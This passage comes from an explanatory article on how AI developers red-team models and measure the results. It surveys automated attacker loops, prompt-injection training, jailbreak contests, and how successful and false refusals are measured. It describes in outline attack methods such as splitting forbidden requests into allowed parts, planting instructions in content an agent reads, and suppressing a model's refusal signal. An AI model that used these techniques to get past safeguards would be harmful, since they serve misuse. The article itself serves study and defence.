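A model that refuses 95% of both kinds of prompt scores 0, the same as one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. The dual-use prompts described legitimate research, so a weakness of the measure is that models score higher on J for refusing requests that a biologist may have good reason to make.

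### Safe partial answers

OpenAI tried to reduce the need for this trade-off by changing what it trained models to do. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which was used for GPT-5. The previous model, o3, had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending mainly on the apparent intent of the request. It answered in full when a prompt asked in neutral technical language for the electrical specifications to ignite a pyrotechnic charge, but refused outright when another prompt asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. Either response could have been a mistake, because both prompts could have come from a fireworks technician or from someone planning an attack.

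Under the new method, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a "safe completion" that gives only general information, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. OpenAI's rules allow a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not practical instructions. With invented scores, three replies to a question on that subject might compare as follows:

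| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview of well-known methods | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A bare refusal is safe but gets a low reward, so training favors responses that are both safe and useful. Multiplying Meta's two scores for the pizza invitation would have had the same effect, giving about 0.49 to the friendly acceptance and 0.03 to the refusal.

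Yuan and colleagues tested training on safe completions by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a model grade the replies. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe replies also scored higher for helpfulness than the other version's, slightly so on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4.

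The model should decline many of the malicious prompts, so its large gain on them is not evidence of fewer false refusals. The scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, and a refusal that adds safety advice or an alternative scores higher. The small gain on harmless prompts is more relevant. On 620 biology prompts, some of them harmless but risky-looking, the new version was equally safe and about half a point more helpful. These averages suggest fewer unnecessary refusals, but they do not show how many harmless requests either version refused.

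Human reviewers also preferred the new method. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's rules, and judged 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but those two models differed in much more than their safety training.

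Partial answers carry a risk that refusals do not, because an attacker may be able to combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, tried this by splitting cyberattacks into individually allowed requests. In four sessions, its testers got a working exploit, and each time a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

Partial answers also make the false refusal rate less informative, because an answer to a harmless request that is too vague to be useful doesn't count as a refusal. In the biology tests by Weidener and colleagues, nine of 18 frontier models often gave hedged, incomplete help with dual-use prompts.

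## Automated attackers in the training loop

Training on attacks requires many successful ones, and people find them more slowly as a model improves. The rate Meta measured for Llama 2 fell from 1.8 violations per person-hour to 0.45, which would increase the time needed to collect 1,000 successful attacks from about 560 person-hours to about 2,200. Developers have therefore added automated red teaming, in which a model writes the attacks.

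According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI built the attacker model of that name mainly because human red-teaming exercises produce valuable examples, but not in the volume or variety that a model needs to become robust through training. Anthropic has also said that attackers can spend weeks or months on a released model, while its developer has hours or days to test it before release, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). In one of Anthropic's bug bounties, people worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

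In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper used model-written attack prompts to extend a collection written by humans. Those models did not learn which prompts worked, whereas an attacker in a training loop does and can change its attacks as the target changes.

### MART: two models trained in turn

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, describe an early loop of this kind, a research project at Meta. The attacker and the target both started as the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model, fine-tuned on a few thousand ordinary instructions. The team also had about 2,400 handwritten attacks. It used about 1,700 of them to teach the attacker to read one attack and write another with the same kind of harm and the same style, and kept the rest for testing. Each round then went as follows:

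1. The attacker reads attacks that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers the new attacks.
3. Llama 2's two reward models score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
4. If the safety score is low, the attack has succeeded. It becomes a training example for the attacker, paired with the older attack that inspired it.
5. If both scores are high, the answer becomes a training example for the target.
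6. The team fine-tunes both models on their new examples and starts the next round with the updated pair.

The helpfulness score keeps bare refusals out of the target's training data. In one test example, a user asked for a tweet claiming that someone was on hard drugs because everyone in San Francisco was. The target called this a harmful stereotype and declined. Its answer scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, too low for training. Another user asked what people who wanted to skip their taxes would ask an accountant. The target warned that skipping taxes was illegal and listed questions about legal ways to save. This answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. The best cut-offs in the team's experiments were 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness.

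Under these rules, the target does not learn directly from a successful attack, because its only answer was unsafe and nobody writes a better one. Instead, the attack leads to similar attacks in the next round, and the target learns from the ones it handles well. Ge and colleagues departed from this procedure twice. In the first round, when few answers were good enough, they used context distillation, the technique from Llama 2 in which a temporary safety instruction produces better answers. In the last round, they had the target answer each attack several times, which made it more likely that one would qualify.

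They measured violation rates on their own stored attacks, on attacks from Anthropic's public collection, and on whatever the attacker had just written:

| Attacks | Before MART | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's stored attacks | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Anthropic's stored attacks | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| The attacker's new attacks | Not measured | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

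In the second round, the violation rate on both stored sets fell by about a third, but the attacker did slightly better than before. Measured only on the stored attacks, the violation rate would have been 10%, while an attacker that had adapted to the model succeeded 32% of the time. The main advantage of updating the attacker is that it finds violations the stored attacks miss. Ge and colleagues also tried an attacker that received examples of attacks but no further training, and it drew the fewest violations of all the attackers they compared.

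The violation rates in the table come from the same safety reward model that chose the training data, so the target could have learned to score well on that model without becoming safer. Ge and colleagues checked this with human annotators, who found that violations on the team's stored attacks fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, just over half. The reduction measured by the reward model was 84.7%. Training against the reward model may not explain the difference, because it also gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 about half the violation rates that people did, and neither had trained on its scores. It seems to have exaggerated the differences between weak and strong models in general. The human figure is the better estimate of what MART achieved.

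Helpfulness scores fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on the team's own prompts and barely changed on a public set. Both sets contained ordinary requests, and Llama 2 showed that results on such requests may not reveal an increase in false refusals on borderline prompts.

Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the attacker's success rate had fallen to near 10%, leaving too few successful attacks for it to learn from in another round. They expected further progress to require attacks from outside the loop, either from people or from a different automated method.

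### Training both sides at once

MART updates its two models in batches, so for most of each round the attacker relies on training against an older version of the target. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that this alternation is inefficient and can be unstable. Their method, AdvGame, also developed at Meta, uses reinforcement learning to update an attacker and a defender together, so that each keeps adapting to the other.

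AdvGame gives the attacker a request and has it write a new version with the same meaning, which another model checks. The attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. The simplest rule would be to reward the attacker whenever the defender does badly, but the attacker could then win by provoking gibberish, which is neither safe nor helpful.

With the detective chatbot, the attacker would disguise "Who killed the colonel?" so that the chatbot answers, and rephrase a question about what the butler served for dinner so that the chatbot refuses. The rephrased questions are borderline prompts, so the loop tests for false refusals as well as violations, whereas MART's attacker tested only for violations.

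Paulus and colleagues also keep the attacker and defender as separate models. A single model in both roles would have to be able to write harmful attacks, which would make it unsafe as a defender, or it might refuse to attack. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did refuse, so their attacker was a version with its refusals removed.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used joint training on a much larger scale, mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. The attacker, GPT-Red, trained by self-play against a varied group of defender models. It earned a reward for each valid failure it caused. The defenders earned one for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they could not earn the reward by stopping work at the first sign of an attack.

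OpenAI trained GPT-Red in many simulated settings. For each one, it specified what GPT-Red could control, such as a banner on a web page or the output of a tool, and what counted as success. The training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, which is designed to carry out attacks that the company's other models should resist.

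OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on prompt-injection scenarios recreated from earlier research, with GPT-5.1 as the target. These scenarios were distinct from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the human red teamers in 13%. Both figures are shares of scenarios, not attempts, so they depend on how many attempts each side made, which OpenAI does not report in its announcement. If every attempt had a 1% chance of working, an attacker would succeed in about 13% of scenarios with 14 attempts at each, and in about 84% with 182. GPT-Red may therefore have written better attacks, made more attempts or both. The distinction hardly matters for producing training data, because volume is part of what developers want from an automated attacker. It matters more for judging whether a skilled person could find the same weaknesses with enough time.

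Other tests suggest that GPT-Red is a skilled attacker. It attacked a programming agent in ten data-theft scenarios it had not trained on, and succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when told to act as a red teamer, while generating less text. It also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

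GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the three models introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is much harder to attack than its predecessors. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, it had a sixth as many failures as the best production model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a family of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. These attacks worked up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

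The rates vary so much because the attacks differ. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 3.8% success rate has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, compared with about 5% for an attacker with a 0.05% success rate.

OpenAI also tested whether the model had become safer by doing less. It reports that general abilities were unaffected and that tests for excessive refusal showed the model had not become safer by refusing too often, but it gives no scores for these tests.

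### Google's attacks on Gemini

Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes automated red teaming as a game between a population of attacker models and the version of Gemini under test. Judge models score the exchanges, and the attackers use the scores to improve. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) applies automated attacks to an assistant with access to a user's private data. The attacker revises its planted instructions until the assistant gives the data away. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks (adversarial fine-tuning), teaching it to ignore the planted instruction and continue with the user's request.

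Google DeepMind found that more capable models were not automatically harder to attack, and that some defences that worked well against fixed attacks worked much less well once the attacker could adapt. The company therefore runs adaptive attacks continually against successive versions of Gemini. Its recent model cards do not show how those versions fared, because their safety percentages exclude red teaming.

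### Anthropic's system against its bug bounty

In February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company publicly committed to building an internal automated red-teaming method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The method would attack Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which are filters that surround Claude. Anthropic had moderate confidence that it would finish by January 2027, and it finished in October 2026.

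Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated attacker with human submissions to bounties the company ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic gave the automated system the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 combinations. The system found a more serious jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

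Anthropic set a demanding test by comparing its system, Anvil, with the best human submission rather than the average one. But Anthropic was judging its own system, and the times do not reflect equal effort because Anvil runs many copies of Claude in parallel. Comparing results for the same number of requests is more informative, and 智东西 reports that Anvil also found more serious jailbreaks on average than people did by that measure.

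The difference was larger when attackers tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic also protects with classifiers. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts. Anvil also succeeded on more tasks, but its worst leaks were about as severe as those the experts found.

Anvil can start from strategies that researchers suggest, such as spreading a request over several messages, and it revises its requests according to which ones get through. It works better when it runs on a stronger version of Claude, and it needs a version without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic left the safeguards on in the attacking model, they blocked up to 97% of the sessions, most of them at the first request.

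### Resistance to one attacker

The same automated attacker can generate the training data and then measure how much the model improved. This is convenient, but the result mainly shows how well the new model resists that attacker.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the steepest falls of this kind. Its attacker builds each request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, for example a forensics expert who wants realistic fake evidence for a courtroom demonstration. When a combination succeeds, the attacker chooses those parts more often. It also writes a harmful reply and a safe one so the team can test whether the reward model prefers the safe reply.

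ARES can find cases in which the chat model gives a harmful answer and the reward model approves of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make such a failure worse. ARES first retrains the reward model on the pairs it got wrong, then uses the corrected reward model to train the chat model. The team applied the method to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. Collecting 4,000 examples took nine hours, and retraining took another four hours.

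In the first search, 63.5% of the attacker's attempts exposed a weakness. When Liang and colleagues repeated the search on the repaired system, 4.3% did. They take this as evidence that a single repair removed the vast majority of discoverable weaknesses, but the conclusion holds only for weaknesses that this attacker could discover. The second search used the same list of topics, personas, goals and tactics that had produced the training data, and, unlike MART's attacker, the attacker's underlying model did not learn to write better attacks between searches.

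The team also ran tests with public collections of harmful requests, which allow a fairer estimate. The comparison includes a second model that went through the same two stages of retraining with 10,800 general safety examples in place of the ARES attacks:

| Replies that were not completely safe | Before safety training | After general safety data | After ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 21% | 6% | 3% |
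| HarmBench | 25% | 12% | 5% |

ARES improved safety on requests that its attacker had not written, with fewer examples than the general data. But these reductions were smaller, at about sevenfold and fivefold, compared with fifteenfold for the attacker's own requests. On StrongReject, the general data alone produced most of the improvement. False refusals on XSTest rose from 7% to 10% after ARES, and to 19% when the team left out the examples that taught the model to answer borderline prompts. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker sends only single text messages and that ARES is not designed to stop attacks such as GCG, which searches for effective strings of characters.

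MART provides evidence of the same problem. Ge and colleagues also tried GCG as the attacker in their loop. It drew the most harmful replies in the first round, but its attacks became much less effective after one round of fine-tuning. However, training against GCG brought only a mediocre improvement on the stored attacks in ordinary language. GCG's attack strings are odd and ungrammatical, so a model can learn to recognise them without learning much about harmful requests.

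The 0.05% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar weakness. OpenAI measured GPT-Red's success in settings held out of training, so the model could not have memorised the scenarios, but it had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI describes no further training of GPT-Red against GPT-5.6. Such training would probably have made the attacker more successful, and OpenAI itself reports that further self-play has turned up new threats that can break existing models.

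A more informative test uses an attack method that the training loop never contained. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open models. In each round, three kinds of automated attack test the current model for weaknesses, and an automated research system tries different ways of training on the successful attacks. It adopts the version with the largest safety gain among those that still follow instructions well and do not refuse too much. If no version qualifies, the loop ends.

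The team then attacked the finished models with X-Teaming, a method that adapts over several messages and was not used in the training. Its average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, so the models must have learned something that carries over to other attacks. X-Teaming still succeeded 17% to 43% of the time, depending on the model.

Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, against X-Teaming. The attack succeeded 56.69% of the time, the best result among the leading commercial and open models in their comparison. OpenAI's very low rate for Sol is consistent with this, because a model can become very good at resisting one kind of attack and remain weak against another. GPT-Red's prompt injections carry hidden instructions from a third party, while X-Teaming makes harmful requests as the user.

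A better attacker can also change the assessment of a model that has not changed. Anthropic's previous best automated system got past the safeguards on 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while the newer Anvil got past them on 118 with a similar budget. With only the older system, Anthropic would have counted 49 tasks as protected, when at most six were.

Anthropic compared three kinds of evidence when it updated the classifiers that protect Claude's hidden reasoning. It replayed stored attacks, let Anvil adapt its attacks to the new defences, and looked at attempts to extract the reasoning in real traffic:

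| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that the classifiers missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. On the replayed attacks, the classifiers appeared to be almost 80 times better. An attacker that could adapt had to spend three to four times as much to succeed. Real traffic is the most relevant measure because those attackers had no connection with Anvil. Their success rate roughly halved against one model and fell to zero against the other. 智东西 adds that Anthropic had made other changes to its protections during the same period, so it did not attribute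 the whole improvement to the work with Anvil.

These figures are for filters, not Claude's training, but the same three measurements would suit a chat model after a round of safety fine-tuning. They would take little more effort than a replay alone, because the developer already has the attacker and the traffic.

### The work left for people

People still find kinds of attack that automated systems miss. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of attacks from bug bounty participants and from Anvil into 54 strategies. People and Anvil had both used 30 of these, only people had used 18, and only Anvil had used six. The strategies only people used had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those only Anvil used, so many of the human strategies were fairly weak. But a developer who trained only on Anvil's attacks would have no examples of a third of the known strategies. A person might also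 improve a weak strategy later, or combine it with something else.

This is the kind of outside help that Ge and colleagues thought MART needed once its attacker had stopped succeeding. A new human attack can restart such a loop because the attacker model can write hundreds of variations on it. A person might take an afternoon to find the trick with the murderer's letter, but a model can change the recipient, occasion and tone in minutes.

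People also decide what the attacker should look for. Meta's loop began with handwritten attacks, and OpenAI had to define what counted as a successful attack in each of GPT-Red's settings. A mistake at this stage affects the rest of the loop. If the publisher of the detective chatbot forgets to count a hint about the murderer as a violation, the attacker will get no reward for extracting hints, and the chatbot will never learn to withhold them.

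The automatic judges also need checking. Three security researchers reviewed 100 replies from ARES's first search and agreed with all of the judge model's "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. Errors this rare are unlikely to explain a fall from 63.5% to 4.3%. For MART, however, human review considerably lowered the estimated improvement.

Human attacks can need checking too. Outside experts told Anthropic that they had bypassed the safeguards in 11 of 22 combinations of cybersecurity task and model. After examining the records, Anthropic did not count nine of the 11 because a weaker or unprotected model had written or run some of the attack code, and its rules required the protected model to carry out every step. But a real attacker could also use a second model, and the experts had shown that this works.

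Developers still use people for tests that should not depend on the training attacker. Cunningham and colleagues relied on human red teaming to compare Anthropic's filters, and OpenAI relied on it in its rounds on GPT-Live. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red teamers alongside successors to GPT-Red. These red teamers produce fewer attacks, but a model trained on GPT-Red's prompt injections has had less opportunity to learn to resist theirs.

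## What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test a company's safety claims by attacking the released model or examining what the company has published. Attacks show how hard the finished model is to break, but usually not which part of its development made it so. Companies' reports cover development, but they rarely give the figures a reader would need to recalculate a result.

### Attacks on a downloaded model

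Llama 2 is a good test case because Meta described its red-team rounds and anyone can download the model. GCG, the automated attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, succeeded 35% of the time against the smallest Llama 2 chat model in the HarmBench tests. Meta's rounds had apparently left the model open to a kind of attack that people typing messages are unlikely to try. GCG takes a lot of computation, though. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that the standard form makes 500 passes with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string.

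A later test of the same attack on the same model found a much lower success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* ran GCG with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, another public collection. One of the researchers read the replies and counted 4.2% as successful attacks. HarmBench's own classifier counted 4.4%, so a stricter judge does not explain the drop from 35%. The two teams used different requests and may have run GCG with different settings. Anyone can repeat a test on a model with open weights, but success rates can differ eightfold if the set-up is not exactly the same.

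The researchers also tried changing the model instead of the prompt, by suppressing the internal signal that leads it to refuse. The success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than with GCG, depending on the model and the judge. Meta's safety training gives little protection against someone who has the parameters and is willing to edit them.

A downloaded model does not change, so the Llama 2 that researchers attack today is the one Meta released in 2023. However, Meta released only the pretrained models and the finished chat models, not the version in which its red teamers found 1.8 violations an hour or any other version from between the rounds. Nobody outside Meta can therefore give the earlier and later versions to new red teamers and check whether the violation rate, γ, fell fourfold. Outsiders can compare the pretrained model with the finished one, but that difference includes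 the effects of training on ordinary example answers, helpfulness training and every kind of safety data.

### Defences trained on recorded attacks

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power, success rates against most of the defences rose above 90%.

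Three of the defences train a model on examples of attacks, much as a developer does after a round of red teaming:

| Defence | Protects against | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% on HarmBench |
| StruQ | Prompt injections | 100% of the cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injections | 96%, compared with 2% for stored attacks |

The MetaSecAlign result is especially relevant to the replay tests that developers report. Both figures come from the same simulated tasks, so they differ mainly in whether the attacker could respond to the defence.

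These results are strong evidence against training on one collection of attacks and then stopping, but weaker evidence against a cycle that keeps collecting new ones. Earlier research on image classifiers found that training gives meaningful protection only if the attacks adapt during training, and only against the kinds of attack it includes. In OpenAI's joint training of GPT-Red and its defenders, the attacks adapt during training. In a cycle with human red teamers, they adapt more slowly, once per round.

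Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could withstand a well-equipped attacker, not how much work it added for the attacker. A defence that turned ten minutes' work into a day's would still count as broken. They also mostly tested research prototypes rather than large developers' flagship models.

The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The participants broke every defence they faced, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios. The comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded. Their combined result is still relevant to a developer whose product has millions of users, because real attackers can share their discoveries.

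### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to break a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each system. The first took 10 minutes, because an attack that was already public worked. On the second, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

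This fortyfold increase is the clearest independent sign that attacks on the best-defended systems have become harder, but it is very imprecise. If the time to a success follows the Poisson model, a single success on each system gives a 95% interval from almost no difference to more than a thousandfold. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since the second system required a new attack. But the 10 minutes excluded the time someone else had spent discovering the public attack used on the first system.

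Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, calls the time taken "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. His examples show that it varies with both the request and the model. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different developers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies also observed that his team's attacks become more sophisticated whenever defences improve. The fortyfold figure would therefore understate the improvement in defences, because better attackers tested the later system.

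The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. In its comparison of two anonymous systems, one took seven hours longer to jailbreak than the other. The institute links this progress to extra layers of protection, including safety training, separate monitoring models and faster repair of known jailbreaks, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one layer. Readers therefore cannot connect the extra seven hours to a particular developer's red-team cycle, or tell whether one developer made both systems.

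Greater general ability does not seem to account for much of the improvement. In data from a public contest on attacking AI agents, the institute found only a weak relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097, so differences in score accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance). By contrast, tests with automated attackers found that the gap in ability between attacker and target predicts attack success well. The two results are compatible if safeguards differ so much between developers that they hide the effect of ability.

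Open-weight models have improved less, partly because developers cannot fix copies that other people already have. Outsiders can examine the effect of training most directly in these models, but these models also have the weakest safeguards. The most resistant systems are commercial products, where outsiders can usually observe only the combined effect of training and filters.

### The same attacks on rival products

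In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models under identical conditions in July 2026 for the non-profit FAR.AI. They assembled 67 techniques, largely from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by experts. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

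| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Differences this large can't be due to chance. But as with γ, the number of successes does not equal the number of separate weaknesses, because the experts relied on a few effective techniques and many of their attacks must overlap.

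Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have universal jailbreaks. Finding none in 1,000 random attacks means that the true share is probably below 0.4%, but there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so several hundred thousand could still work. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which were the most effective kind in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

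The team also tested some earlier models. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so the test cannot show whether their successors improved. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more in total. xAI had apparently fixed one area without making the model safer overall.

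According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which can show improvement but not whether the model is secure. A developer that started with as many jailbreaks as Grok has in the table could halve that number and still have hundreds more than its strongest competitors.

### A contest with 4,508 attackers

Many of these models already have successors. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 4,508 people attacked 26 models without knowing which was which. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

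An attempt here is a single message from a participant. An attack that takes ten messages to work counts as one success and nine failures, so the success rate per conversation would be higher. Attacks probably succeeded hundreds of times even against the most resistant model. If the attempts were divided evenly, each model would have received about 220,000, and a 0.3% success rate would mean about 660 successes.

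Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, had any success. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Most of the unsuccessful participants must therefore have given up early or been much less skilled than the rest. As in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, a few people probably had a large influence on the result.

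The tracker does not show hours for the contest, so readers cannot calculate successes per person-hour. They also cannot reliably track progress across the company's 19 contests since September 2024, because the participants, prizes, tasks and models can all change between contests. Including the same old model in every contest would help, because changes in the attack success rate against it would reveal changes in the attackers.

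Gray Swan's benchmarks are better for comparing models. Two of them test resistance to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons, and each has results for 54 models. Jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of single attempts on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in the same week, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, unlike Anthropic's published attacks, but this means outsiders cannot examine the items or repeat the test.

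Scale AI, which sells red teaming to developers, published a comparable test in November. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company sent 1,849 handwritten requests for help with cyberattacks to six models. An open-weight model had the highest violation rate, 44%. All the closed models stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Each request was a single message, so the low rates do not show how the closed models would perform against a persistent attacker. The gap between open and closed models agrees with the UK institute's findings.

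### Products that change after release

Commercial models are also difficult to check because the developer can change them at any time. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers keep adjusting the safeguards around their models. An outsider who repeats a published test a month later may get a different result even if both tests were accurate. Timm and colleagues give the week of their tests for this or a similar reason, and any independent result for a commercial product needs to be dated at least that precisely.

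Developers' own comparisons have the same problem. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those it first released. If OpenAI has strengthened GPT-5.6 Sol since launch, comparing Astra with the current version understates the difference between the two models at launch. OpenAI also warns against comparing the card's scores with those in older cards, because it changes its policies, graders and datasets.

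Some tests disappear altogether. For example, OpenAI has dropped its saturated test of prompt injections in connected services. That is sensible, but readers can no longer check whether a weakness that OpenAI fixed in 2025 has come back, unless they build a similar test themselves.

### What the developers' reports disclose

The reports could fill some of these gaps. The table below compares seven of them on the information a reader would need to assess a red-team cycle. "In outline" means the report describes the item without enough detail to repeat the work.

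| Report | Attackers | Hours | Version attacked | What counted as success | Use in training | Result of each round | Full set of attacks released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Number and fields | No | In outline | No | In outline | No | No |
| Llama 2 | Number and backgrounds | No | In outline | For rated tests, not for γ | In outline | First and last γ for one model | No |
| Llama 3 | Fields, no number | No | In outline | For rated tests | In outline | No | No |
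| Phi-3 | One team, two styles of attack | No | In outline | Automatic scores that people checked | In outline | Total reduction only | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Types of tester | Over 1,000 for Fable 5, in press reports | Final versions unless noted | Differs by test | In outline | No | No |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No number | No | Not for red teaming | For automated tests only | No | Change from an earlier model | No |
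| GPT-6 Astra | Four firms and internal teams | Processor time for one automated test | Full system, and bare model in some tests | Yes, for outside firms | In outline | Comparison with an earlier model | No |

None of these reports gives both the number of successful attacks and the hours of work for two successive rounds. Llama 2's comes closest because it gives a first and a last value of γ, but it doesn't give the hours used to calculate them. The newer cards are much longer than the older reports and cover many more risks, but they contain no more information about individual rounds. They do define a successful attack better. For example, OpenAI's criteria for a jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra are more precise than anything in the GPT-4 report.

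Anyone can download Llama 3 and attack it, but Meta acknowledged that its safety figures "are not reproducible externally", because the benchmarks are internal. Without Meta's prompts, outsiders cannot check whether the violation rate matches the published one. If they find a higher rate with other prompts, that does not show that Meta's figure was wrong.

Anthropic released the attacks from its 2022 study, and the final versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3 are public. To check a complete cycle, an outsider would need both the attacks and the models from the same project, including the versions between rounds.

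### Why success rates from different reports don't compare

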